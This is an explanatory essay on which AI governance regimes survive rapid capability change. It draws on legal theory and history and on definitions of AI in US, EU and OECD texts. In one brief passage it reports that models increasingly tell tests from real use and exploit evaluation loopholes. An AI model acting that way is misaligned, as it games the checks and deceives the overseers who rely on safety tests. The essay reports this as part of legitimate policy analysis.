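# Which AI governance regimes survive rapid capability change and which fail quietly

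## What it means for a rule to survive or fail quietly

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and promises that governments and companies use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. A governance regime is one group of these rules or commitments, together with whoever applies, checks and revises them. Drafters write rules for the AI systems they know, and officials then apply them to later systems. Some rules still work well, and some fail publicly. Others stay in force and everyone obeys them, but they no longer cover the danger they were written for.

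AI governance regimes fall into three families. Voluntary principles are statements or commitments that a company or state adopts by choice and that no authority can enforce. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risk as their models grow stronger, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A moderate technical mandate is a binding rule that permits an activity but requires tests, safeguards, documents or reports. California's SB 53 of September 2025, among other requirements, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a safety incident (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). A prohibition is a binding rule that forbids a practice, product or transfer. The EU AI Act, for instance, forbids building a facial-recognition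 database by indiscriminately scraping pictures of faces from the internet or security cameras.

### The working parts of a rule

Each of these rules has five parts. The definition sets what kind of thing the rule is about, such as an "AI system", a "model" or a "developer". The trigger is the test for whether the rule applies to a given model, company or event, and it is often a number or a moment such as the day of release. The duty is what the covered party must do or not do. Enforcement covers how anyone finds out about a breach and what happens then. The revision procedure sets who may change the text, on what evidence and how fast.

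In SB 53 these pieces vary in strength. The law expressly applies to models that a company uses only in-house, but Kwon and Casper point out that one of its trigger terms, "extensively", has no definition, and that no register exists of the developers it covers. The duty includes a quarterly summary of internal use, but the law gives no guidance on which model changes call for an update between summaries. For enforcement, the state receives confidential risk summaries without the underlying test data, and no independent body verifies them, although the law protects whistleblowers. Provisions for revision can vary just as widely. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores a law lowest if it has no provision for monitoring technology, and highest if it has continuous monitoring and a fast, formal route from the findings to a change of policy.

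Voluntary principles, prohibitions and technical mandates each depend on different parts. Voluntary principles have no outside enforcement, and the company that wrote them also revises them. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, listed dangerous capabilities to watch for and plans to decide in its own regular reviews whether to expand the list; *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls for a mechanism for deciding when to add a new risk. A prohibition has the simplest duty, because the covered party only has to refrain, so it depends almost entirely on whether its definition still fits. A technical mandate has the most parts that can fail, though it usually also has the most people assigned to check it.

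### What changes when the technology changes

A general-purpose AI model is a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to plan a trip, and it also takes computing power. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little human help.

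A capability jump is a large rise in what AI systems can do within the time it takes to change a rule. The same advance may therefore be a jump for a parliament but routine for a company that reviews its framework every quarter. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) says that some advanced abilities appear suddenly past a certain scale rather than growing steadily with a model's size, which would leave even an attentive rule-maker little warning.

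A new model type is a system built, trained or used in a way the rule's drafters did not have in mind. One example from the same work is the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models, which quickly replaced recurrent neural networks in language processing. Training methods also change. For most of the past decade, progress came largely from bigger training runs, but since the start of 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, more of it has come from refining models after pre-training and letting them compute for longer before they answer. They also describe distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have used it to fine-tune highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples.

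New ways of using a model are a separate case because the model itself need not change. A developer can turn last year's chatbot into an agent by giving it a browser and a payment card. It can also reserve a model for its own staff, which is called internal deployment. A rule based only on how a model was built doesn't account for either of these uses.

### Survival, loud failure and quiet failure

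A rule survives a change in the technology if it still covers and reduces the risk it was made for, even if its wording changes. A regime whose officials notice a gap and close it in time has survived, arguably better than one whose vague text nobody has had to apply to a hard case.

A rule fails loudly when people openly break it, a legislature repeals or suspends it, or a court strikes it down. It fails quietly when it stays in force and everyone appears to obey it, but it no longer addresses the risk. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) defines regulatory failure as intervention that misses its stated objectives or produces net social harm. Quiet failure meets that definition, even though it produces none of the usual evidence (breaches, lawsuits, public repeal).

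*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, warns of a problem similar to quiet failure called "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the committees, documents and reviews that satisfy a regulator without materially changing its practices or its risks. Technical change can produce the same result even when a company meets every requirement in good faith. This case is probably harder to detect, since an investigator would find no gap between what the company reports and what it does.

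Over-inclusive rules are also more likely to draw complaints than under-inclusive ones. Businesses have every reason to object when a rule burdens them in cases outside its purpose. When a rule misses cases within its purpose, the people left unprotected mostly do not know, and the companies it leaves alone have no reason to bring it up. Quiet failures are therefore likely to be mainly gaps in coverage or duties that have stopped working.

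Experts looking at the same law can disagree about its prospects. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a structured survey of specialists on European AI policy, asked whether the EU AI Act's risk-based approach would prove future-proof as general-purpose systems grow more capable. About a third of respondents thought it likely, about a quarter thought it unlikely, and 43 percent were neutral. One of them called the Act's definitions too broad and ambiguous, while others took the same breadth for a strength. Such disputes are easier to settle when "future-proof" becomes four narrower questions:

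1. Does the rule still cover what its makers meant it to cover?
2. Does the duty still reduce the risk?
3. If not, would anyone notice?
4. How long would repair take?

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Required tests could therefore miss a dangerous ability even if the law covers exactly the right models and every developer runs the tests.

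### An invented rule, tried on three models

A hypothetical law requires every AI model above 175 billion parameters to be tested before release. That is the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, so someone drafting a rule around then might well have chosen it. The law's purpose is to catch models that could help a novice make a biological weapon. An agency keeps a file of test reports and fines any developer who releases a model above the threshold without one. Only the legislature can change the threshold. The law works when it passes, because every model capable enough to worry about is above the threshold and every developer wants to sell what it builds.

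Then a developer uses ordinary methods to train a model with 60 billion parameters that outperforms older, much larger ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists such methods in its discussion of limits on training compute, the measure that real laws tend to use: better algorithms reach a given ability with less compute, distillation transfers a strong model's skill to a cheaper one, and longer inference raises performance without further training. All of these can also get around a limit on parameters, because they make the rule's numerical threshold outdated. If the size needed for a given ability halves every year (another invented figure), a dangerous capability that took 700 billion parameters when the rule passed takes 175 billion two years later, and the rule no longer covers it.

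Meanwhile, the agency records 100 percent compliance, because every model above the limit has its report. The developer of the 60-billion model has broken no law and hidden nothing. The legislature could lower the limit to 50 billion, which would cover this model along with many harmless ones, but the new limit would become outdated in the same way.

Now suppose that a company builds a product out of twenty models of 40 billion parameters each, one to plan and others to search, write code and check results. Together they have 800 billion parameters, but no single model comes near the limit. The definition fails here because the rule applies to each model separately, while the dangerous ability belongs to the whole system. The industry commonly distinguishes models from systems. Bengio and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which combines several models of different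 sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software.

Lowering the limit would not help much in this case. If it were 30 billion parameters, the company would have to test all twenty models, but it would test them separately and might find each one harmless. Kwon and Casper note that AI systems working together can behave in ways that none of them would alone. Nothing draws attention to the gap either. An official checking the company's records would find twenty truthful entries, all under the existing limit. Customers would see a single product and have no reason to ask about parameters.

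Finally, a developer might build a model of 500 billion parameters and never release it. The model is well over the size limit and fits the definition exactly, but the duty is due "before release", so it never takes effect. The rule is tied to the wrong event, and enforcement fails as a result. Internal deployment, as Kwon and Casper observe, doesn't generate the user reports, outside research and press coverage that a product on the market does, so regulators cannot reliably work out for themselves which systems exist or what they can do. In-house versions also tend to run with fewer safeguards. Some are "helpful-only" models, built to comply with any request, and some can read the company's code or launch training runs.

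This last model is the least hypothetical of the three. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected the most advanced AI systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that developers were increasingly using highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Outsiders depend largely on the company's consent to learn about this use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided a rare inside view of a leading developer in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions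 and say where the redactions mattered, which is much more than the agency in the invented example would get.

### The time available for repair

Legal scholars call the lag of law behind technology the pacing problem. Its severity depends on how fast each changes, and technology has sped up. METR tracks the pace of AI progress with the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50-percent horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can run unattended, and the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

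*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can accomplish doubles about every seven months. At that rate, complexity more than triples in a year, and if the trend lasted, it would grow about elevenfold while a rule was being amended over two years. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect more than four years after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

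Capability tests also become outdated this quickly. In May 2026, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable on the task suite it was then using. A law that required that suite would have mandated tasks too short to test the strongest models.

The assessment of Anthropic supports the same conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it as finding that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had stepped up once and was otherwise steady. The acceleration becomes clear once the data include unreleased models, which a release-based trigger does not cover.

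Analysts disagree about how far to trust such figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026) is more critical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's measure at 80 percent success are 33 and 41 times those the two companies actually see, and that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

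If Naam is right, legislatures have more time to correct an outdated number than METR's trend suggests. The extra time would do little to fix the invented rule's other problems. However fast AI progresses, a company can make an ordinary business decision to assemble a product from small models or keep a large model in-house.

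## What legal scholars have learned about rules and changing technology

Scholars were studying how rules for railways, radio and computers had aged long before any legislature drafted a law on AI. Two well-known theories concern timing. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control" in which people can change a technology cheaply while it is young, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the harm is hard to foresee because a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people build it into products, sell it widely and come to rely on it.

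Collingridge preferred making decisions that people can later reverse or correct to trying to forecast better. The same standard applies to rules, so a crude threshold that an agency can change in a month may be safer than a careful one that only a parliament can change.

The other theory is the pacing problem, which Gary Marchant, an American law professor, set out in a 2011 chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*. He attributed it to laws that assume a technology will stay roughly as it is, and to legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower to update them. Thierer (2022), who favours light regulation, adds that regulators who try to oversee every innovation spread their staff and money too thin.

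The two theories point to different remedies. Faster lawmaking would help if rules fail mainly because lawmakers are slow, but not if they fail because nobody yet understands the harm, since lawmakers would still write the wrong rule.

### Four problems after a technical change

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) compared legal disputes over railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation and genetic testing, and found four recurring problems. The simplest is that a new activity may need its own rule to ban, limit or encourage it.

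New technology can also make it unclear how an existing rule applies. Courts in nineteenth-century Illinois had to decide whether a railway line was more like a public highway or private land, because the answer affected who paid for injured animals. They first decided it one way and later the other, ruling for the railway both times. In vitro fertilisation made the word "mother" ambiguous, because one woman could now provide the egg and another give birth.

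Bennett Moses uses two philosophers to explain why careful drafting can remove only some of this uncertainty. H.L.A. Hart observed that a word such as "vehicle" has a clear core and a doubtful edge. A drafter can reduce the doubt by stating whether bicycles and roller skates count. Friedrich Waismann made the more troubling point that the world can change so that a clear word becomes unclear. A lawmaker in 1800 had no reason to define "mother", because a woman could not yet give birth to a child conceived from another woman's egg.

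Rules can also become under-inclusive or over-inclusive. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects workers with disabilities, but genetic tests let employers learn that a healthy person was likely to fall ill later. In 1995, the agency that enforces the Act interpreted it to cover such people. But the Supreme Court read the present-tense verb "limits" in the Act's definition to exclude potential disabilities. Congress closed the gap with a separate statute in 2008. Lawmakers often accept a loose fit between a rule and its purpose for the sake of clarity or compromise, but this gap was unintended.

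The last problem is obsolescence, which Bennett Moses traces to three causes: the regulated conduct gives way to something else, the reason for the rule disappears, or enforcement becomes too expensive. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is an example of the first. Congress wanted copyright owners to be paid for digital copying, which at the time was done on digital tapes. Copying then moved to the internet, and copyright owners received nothing under the Act for most of it.

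The Radio Act of 1927 lost much of its original justification as technology changed. When Congress passed it, the only way to prevent interference was to give each transmitter its own frequency. Techniques dating back to the 1940s let several transmitters share a frequency. Regulators have since opened more of the spectrum to shared use, although exclusive rights may still be the best arrangement for other reasons.

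Some American states tried to keep grazing land open by letting farmers claim compensation for cattle damage only if they had built a proper fence. Barbed wire then made fencing cheap, farmers enclosed large tracts, and these laws too stopped serving their purpose.

The tape law fits the definition of quiet failure well. Manufacturers of digital recorders could comply with it fully while the copying that worried Congress went on elsewhere. *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* (Kaminski, 2023) offers a general explanation. Lawmakers balance interests with a particular setting in mind, and a change in how people use technology can alter that setting and undermine the rule's goals.

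"Technology" is therefore a poor target for regulation. The electric can opener was once a new technology, and it needed no new law. New technology matters legally when it lets people do something that existing rules did not anticipate. Leenes (2026), in *Regulating the new*, quotes Bennett Moses's later advice to ask how existing legal frameworks ought to change as activities change, rather than how to "regulate technology".

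### Techlaw and its application to AI

*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) turns observations like these into a procedure. "Techlaw" is its shorthand for the study of how law and technology interact. A judge, legislator or agency first identifies what is uncertain, which may be whether existing law applies, whether it still achieves its aims, or which institution has the authority and competence to act. The last kind of uncertainty matters for quiet failure because a gap can stay open when two agencies each think it is the other's job.

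The next step is to choose a default. A permissive approach lets a technology spread until someone shows a need for rules, and a precautionary one restricts it until someone shows it is safe. Crootof and Ard point out that this choice also determines who has to organise to seek new rules, which is the people harmed under a permissive default and those who profit under a precautionary one. Early mistakes are less likely to be corrected when the people they harm are scattered or politically weak.

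Officials choose a response only after the procedure's earlier steps. They can stretch old law by analogy, write new law or rethink the whole regime. Analogies are quick, but they can become hard to change, so Crootof and Ard want officials to re-examine them regularly.

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, applied techlaw to AI in *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) and in his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). The earlier work treats changes in how people use AI, and in how that use affects others, as both the reason for regulation and its target. The book divides AI into four layers (techniques, capabilities, applications and social impacts), according to *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026).

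A law can target a technique, such as neural networks; a capability, such as writing malware; an application, such as AI in hiring; or an impact, such as discrimination. A new training method can make a law on neural networks obsolete and leave a law on discrimination unaffected. But officials who act only on impacts may have to wait until someone has been harmed.

Maas also asks regulators to identify what kind of problem they face before choosing an instrument. The six kinds are ethical challenges, security threats, physical safety risks, structural changes in society, shared benefits that need coordination, and disruption of governance itself. The last includes cases where AI changes what counts as evidence or automates an established legal practice. Rayón-Viña objects that the scheme requires skilled analysts and cooperation between departments, which many governments lack, and that Maas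 says little about who would build or pay for this capacity. The objection seems fair and applies to most proposals for adaptive regulation.

### The dispute over technology-neutral rules

The most popular drafting remedy is the technology-neutral rule, which specifies an effect or function instead of a particular technique. Its supporters expect it to treat competing products fairly and to need fewer revisions. Emissions trading is a standard example, because it rewards companies for cutting carbon and lets them choose how. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, credits this approach with helping EU telecommunications law adapt to large technical changes.

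Bennett Moses tests the idea on car brakes. A law that requires every new car to have anti-lock brakes favours one product and would hold back a better one. An improved law requires each car to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road. This is fair to every existing kind of brake, but a future car that bounced harmlessly off obstacles might fail the test even though it served the law's purpose. The drafter can make the wording more general, but someone can always imagine another vehicle that it treats wrongly. Eventually only a duty to preserve human life remains, which would never go out of date but would probably have little effect on how anyone designs a car.

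The recommendation is therefore to draft laws at the most general level that still works in practice, and to rely on institutions for the rest. A legislature can set the goal and let an expert agency write the details, while judges interpret the text in light of its purpose. But an agency that regulates vehicle safety can do nothing about a way of travelling that involves no vehicle. American agencies also lost some discretion in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

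Three other scholars raised objections to technology-neutral law that matter for AI. Bert-Jaap Koops warned that wording general enough to last can leave people unsure what it requires. Chris Reed argued that a text can look neutral and still favour one technology in practice. Paul Ohm, writing about surveillance law, objected that neutral wording lets government powers grow with each new device without a vote by legislators. Ohm preferred technology-specific laws in many cases because, as Ojanen explains, they bring the question back to parliament more regularly. On this view, the public benefits when a law visibly goes out of date. A neutral law may stay current, but its reach can change without anyone noticing.

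Ojanen examined whether neutrality makes the EU AI Act more durable, looking at the Act's scope, capacity to anticipate risks and enforcement. The analysis covered nine policy documents, including the final Act, all of which mention neutrality or future-proofing.

Neutrality had mixed results. The Act's broad definition of AI helped, but the Act would have been severely outdated without its specific provisions for general-purpose models, which departed from neutrality. France, Germany and Italy initially opposed those provisions, arguing from neutrality that the Act should regulate uses and not the technology. Had their argument prevailed, an important new type of model would have been largely outside the law.

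Ojanen found that general wording on risk leaves much of the work to industry-dominated standards bodies, and that companies may have an incentive to under-report the risks they assess. A duty to look for "reasonably foreseeable risks" also does little about abilities nobody foresaw. The European Commission can amend parts of the Act without a full legislative process, which makes the Act more adaptable but weakens parliamentary control.

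A study of documents can find gaps in a law's text but cannot show how well the law works, and Ojanen describes the Act's durability as only potential. Industry tended to use "future-proof" to mean a law that leaves room for innovation, while civil society groups used it to mean one that keeps protecting people. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* rejects the EU's goal of a future-proof law altogether, because AI develops new properties that cannot be predicted.

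### Rules on means, results and management

*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, distinguishes three kinds of rule. In the brake example, the requirement to fit anti-lock brakes is a rule on means, and a maximum stopping distance is a rule on results. The third kind, a rule on management, would require the carmaker to study how its cars cause deaths, write a plan to prevent them and keep records for inspectors. Much food-safety law works this way. Coglianese and Lazer thought rules on management were most useful where companies differ a lot and the government cannot easily measure the result it wants, and both conditions seem to hold for advanced AI.

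The distinction suggests that a rule on means will go out of date soonest, but its failure will be easy to see because companies with a better method will complain. A rule on results can survive many new methods as long as the measurement still tracks the harm. If something other than slow braking came to cause most road deaths, officials could go on recording excellent stopping distances for years.

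The text of a management rule could last longest, because it requires the company to look for new hazards without specifying a method or a number. The rule is weakest at inspection, where inspectors have to tell a serious plan from one that is merely well written. Coglianese has argued elsewhere that successful regulation of new technology depends most of all on "top quality people" who understand it. Without them, companies can easily get away with symbolic compliance, and little in their paperwork would reveal it.

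### The 180-day rule for stored email

The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 had several of these weaknesses in a single clause. Police needed a warrant, which requires probable cause, to obtain the contents of an email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. For older emails, they could use a subpoena or a lesser court order if they notified the customer, and the Act let them delay the notice.

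The six-month cutoff made some sense in 1986. Storage was expensive, and customers typically dialled in and downloaded their messages, and the provider then deleted its copies. Congress reasoned that a message left with the provider for more than six months was closer to an ordinary business record than to a private letter.

Cheap storage ended that way of using email. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, it offered each user a free gigabyte and encouraged people to stop deleting messages. Old email became a personal archive, but the Act protected it less than newer messages. Neutral wording didn't prevent this. "Electronic storage" is about as general a phrase as a drafter could choose, although courts disagreed about whether it covered messages that the customer had already opened. The Act became outdated because its age cutoff relied on assumptions about prices and habits that no longer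 held.

The people affected had little chance of noticing. Investigators obtained about 27,000 of Ohio businessman Steven Warshak's emails without a warrant, and he learned of it only about a year later. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of stored email, even where the Act did not. The decision was binding in only four states, but large providers began to demand warrants across the country. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that it saw no principled basis for the 180-day line. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to remove it, but the bill died in the Senate.

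The main fix therefore came from a court and a few companies, 24 years after the Act passed. Congress failed to correct the text even when almost everyone agreed on what was wrong with it.

### The argument for fewer special rules

A sceptic could read that history as a reason to write fewer special rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the general law of injury, contract, property and crime is as ready for AI as it was for earlier inventions. It says that new technologies since the printing press have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting rules are brittle. Lawmakers cannot gather the detailed and changing knowledge that good technical rules require, and large companies help to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Agencies also face so many procedural hurdles that they avoid updating old rules, a problem scholars call ossification.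 Dickinson wants any new law to be "rare, modest, and general".

In an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses makes the related point that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Courts have also adapted rules without a statute. When businesses began keeping records on computers, the rule of evidence required an original record. A constantly updated computer file has no original, so many courts changed the rule and admitted printouts.

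The telephone is an even better example of the incumbent entrenchment Dickinson warns about. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, report that daily calls per 1,000 Americans rose from 37 in 1895 to 391 in 1910, after Alexander Graham Bell's monopoly ended and thousands of competitors entered the market. Congress then passed the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910, which they call the direct cause of AT&T's monopoly.

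Railway safety is a harder case for Dickinson, because general law reacted too late and a special statute had to fix the problem. In 1842 a Massachusetts court held that railway employees accepted the ordinary risks of their work, partly because it thought employees were best placed to prevent accidents. New brakes and automatic couplers later gave the companies far more control over safety. But companies could still use the 1842 rule as a defence, and those that did not have to pay for injuries had little reason to buy the equipment. Bennett Moses reports that in 1890 only 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes, and about a third had automatic couplers. In 1893 Congress made safety equipment compulsory and took the defence away from companies that did not use it.

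Judges had the power to change the defence themselves, as Dickinson could point out, but common-law rules can fossilise, as Bennett Moses notes, and injured workers suffered from the delay. The early internet is a less clear test of judge-made law because it shows a failure of regulatory restraint in general. Black and Murray describe Western governments that were reluctant to be the first to regulate it and passed only scattered laws. By around 2010, a few platforms had gained effective control.

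Contrary to Dickinson, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* that AI's opacity, autonomy and systemic risks require technology-specific governance. The railway case suggests, more narrowly, that general law works best when victims can tell who harmed them, sue, and receive adequate compensation. It works much less well when existing doctrine protects the party best able to prevent the harm, or when the harm would be too large to compensate afterwards. Some AI harms, such as fraud and defamation, are familiar to general law, but a biological attack carried out with a model's help would not be.

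### Predictions that the AI record can test

If Bennett Moses is right, named techniques and fixed numbers in AI rules should go out of date well before the purposes behind them do, and agencies should update them sooner than legislatures do. It would count against the first claim if broad definitions needed rewriting within a few years, and against the second if agencies had the power to update a number but didn't.

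Crootof and Ard's account implies that how quickly lawmakers fix a legal mistake depends on whom it harms. If that is right, they will relax duties that burden large AI developers faster than they close gaps that expose the public. It would count against the account if well-funded companies complained for years about an obviously excessive rule while officials quickly extended protection to people who had never asked for it.

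Management rules, which leave AI companies to write their own safety plans, will probably not need rewording for several generations of models. It will be harder to tell whether the plans still reduce risk, and the useful evidence for that will come from inspections and incidents rather than the number of plans filed.

If Dickinson is right, special AI laws will need early amendment and will favour established companies, while courts will handle most AI disputes with existing doctrine. The best evidence for this view would be a special law that stayed in force unamended and prevented less harm than the general law it displaced. Early amendment alone would be weaker evidence, because by Collingridge's standard a rule that officials can correct quickly is working as it should.

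## Legal definitions of artificial intelligence and how they aged

An AI law applies only to systems that meet its definition of "AI". Drafters have four main ways to write that definition. They can list techniques, such as machine learning. They can compare the machine with people, as the computer scientist Marvin Minsky did in 1969 when he wrote of things "that would require intelligence if done by men". They can describe a function, such as producing predictions from data. Or they can avoid the general term and name a use, such as recognising faces for the police.

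A definition that lists techniques misses those invented later, and one that lists uses misses new uses. A definition based on function can cover a great deal of ordinary software. One that compares AI with people depends on what people currently find impressive. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) collects many such definitions, including one from the British government's Office for AI about tasks "commonly thought to require intelligence". John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". If McCarthy was right, the British wording could stop covering a system simply because people got used to it.

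### An American definition written for budgets

Congress enacted an influential American definition of AI in August 2018, in section 238 of the defence authorisation act for 2019. It has five overlapping parts. The first covers systems that cope with "varying and unpredictable circumstances" with little human supervision, and systems that learn from data. The other four cover systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, systems built to "think or act like a human", techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", and systems "designed to act rationally". The definition combines three of the four approaches, leaving out only the list of uses.

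Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in a 2026 collection of AI definitions, traces this breadth to the Defense Department's need for a common vocabulary to plan its spending and to give one senior official responsibility for AI, at a time of growing concern about China. Still, in the same section, Congress also required the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition of AI by August 2019 (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

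The text predates today's large language models, and Aspen Digital asks whether they fit comfortably within it. They appear to fit easily, since they are neural networks that learn from data. It is less clear whether the text covers much older technology, such as basic statistical models and software that follows hand-written rules, but its phrase about approximating a cognitive task arguably could.

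Businesses usually object to over-inclusive rules, but being covered by this definition could bring them money. Aspen Digital warns that the definition encourages "AI washing", in which sellers label ordinary software as AI to attract funding. Aspen Digital adds that courts have done little to interpret the text, and that the wording has caused problems when officials reused it for regulation, which needs more precision than a budget does.

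### The EU's list of techniques

The European Commission's initial proposal, published in April 2021, defined AI as software "developed with one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" that could generate outputs for "human-defined objectives". Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) lists the annex's three groups: machine learning, including deep learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists; and statistical approaches, together with search and optimisation methods.

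The Commission also gave itself the power to update the list by amending the annex through delegated acts, which let it change details of a law without new legislation. A European Parliament summary described the result as "a single future-proof definition of AI".

The third group caused trouble because much ordinary software uses statistics and search. Member state governments, meeting in the Council, wanted a clearer boundary. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which ministers took up on 6 December, limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It also required an AI system to have "elements of autonomy" and to infer "how to achieve a given set of objectives". A recital, an introductory paragraph that helps readers interpret a law, excluded systems that run on rules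 "defined solely by natural persons". BusinessEurope, which represents European employers, commended the Council's work on the definition.

The change was smaller than it looked, because although the statistical group had disappeared with Annex I, a new recital listed logistic regression, Bayesian estimation and search methods as examples of machine learning. Software clearly dropped out only if it just executed human-written rules or calculated statistics without learning from the data. The Council also added generative AI to the definition by name, in a document dated five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

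Annex I would have covered every major language model released since it disappeared, because all of them use machine learning, the first item on its list. Obsolescence therefore doesn't explain its disappearance. This qualifies the expectation, drawn from Bennett Moses's work, that named techniques go out of date early. Machine learning is so general a technique that naming it is almost like describing a function. A list that named only supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, would have aged badly. Language models do most of their learning by predicting the next piece of a text, which needs no human labels.

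### The OECD revision and the final Act

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, defined AI by function. Its voluntary 2019 AI Principles described AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Its members approved a new version of the definition in November 2023.

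The main change to the OECD's definition was to drop "human-defined" and allow objectives to be "explicit or implicit". The OECD gave the example of ChatGPT, whose developers do not program its objectives directly. It acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The members also added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the Principles apply to generative AI. The OECD considers content a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so the addition clarified the definition without widening it. The OECD also had a diplomatic reason for the revision, which was to match the laws and policies then taking shape in the EU and Japan. Its members updated the definition before finishing their wider review of the Principles.

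Of all these texts, the 2019 version came closest to becoming too narrow, because a developer could have argued that a model with learned objectives did not have "human-defined" ones. This would have had little practical effect, since nobody can enforce the Principles. It would have mattered more in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which used the same phrase and was meant to become binding law. A broad functional definition needed revision after four and a half years, which counts somewhat against the view that general wording lasts.

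Article 3(1) of the final AI Act closely follows the revised OECD text. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The article lists no techniques, although a recital still gives the Council's two families of techniques as examples.

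The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the EU AI Act's definition into seven elements. Most of them exclude very little, so whether a system qualifies depends almost entirely on whether it "infers". The machine can be a quantum computer or even a biological system, provided it computes. A system is autonomous enough if it produces an answer that nobody specified exactly, even if a person typed in the data. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition says a system "may" exhibit it, and objectives can be explicit or implicit.

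The Commission's power to revise the definition shrank as the Act was negotiated. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have let it amend the list of techniques. The Council removed that power but would have let the Commission specify and update techniques through implementing acts. Under the final Act, the Commission issues non-binding guidelines on the definition, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. A definition without a list needs fewer updates, but if "infers" turns out to be the wrong test, no official can quickly replace it.

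### The line against ordinary software

The Commission published its guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They exclude four kinds of software, three of which are basic data processing, classical heuristics and simple prediction. Basic data processing includes databases, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards. Classical heuristics are programmed rules of thumb, and the Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by a fixed method. Simple prediction includes forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

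The remaining exclusion covers systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation. The European Commission applies it even to some uses of machine learning, such as approximating the physics of clouds in a weather model or allocating a satellite's bandwidth. Spam filters and image classifiers, by contrast, count as AI.

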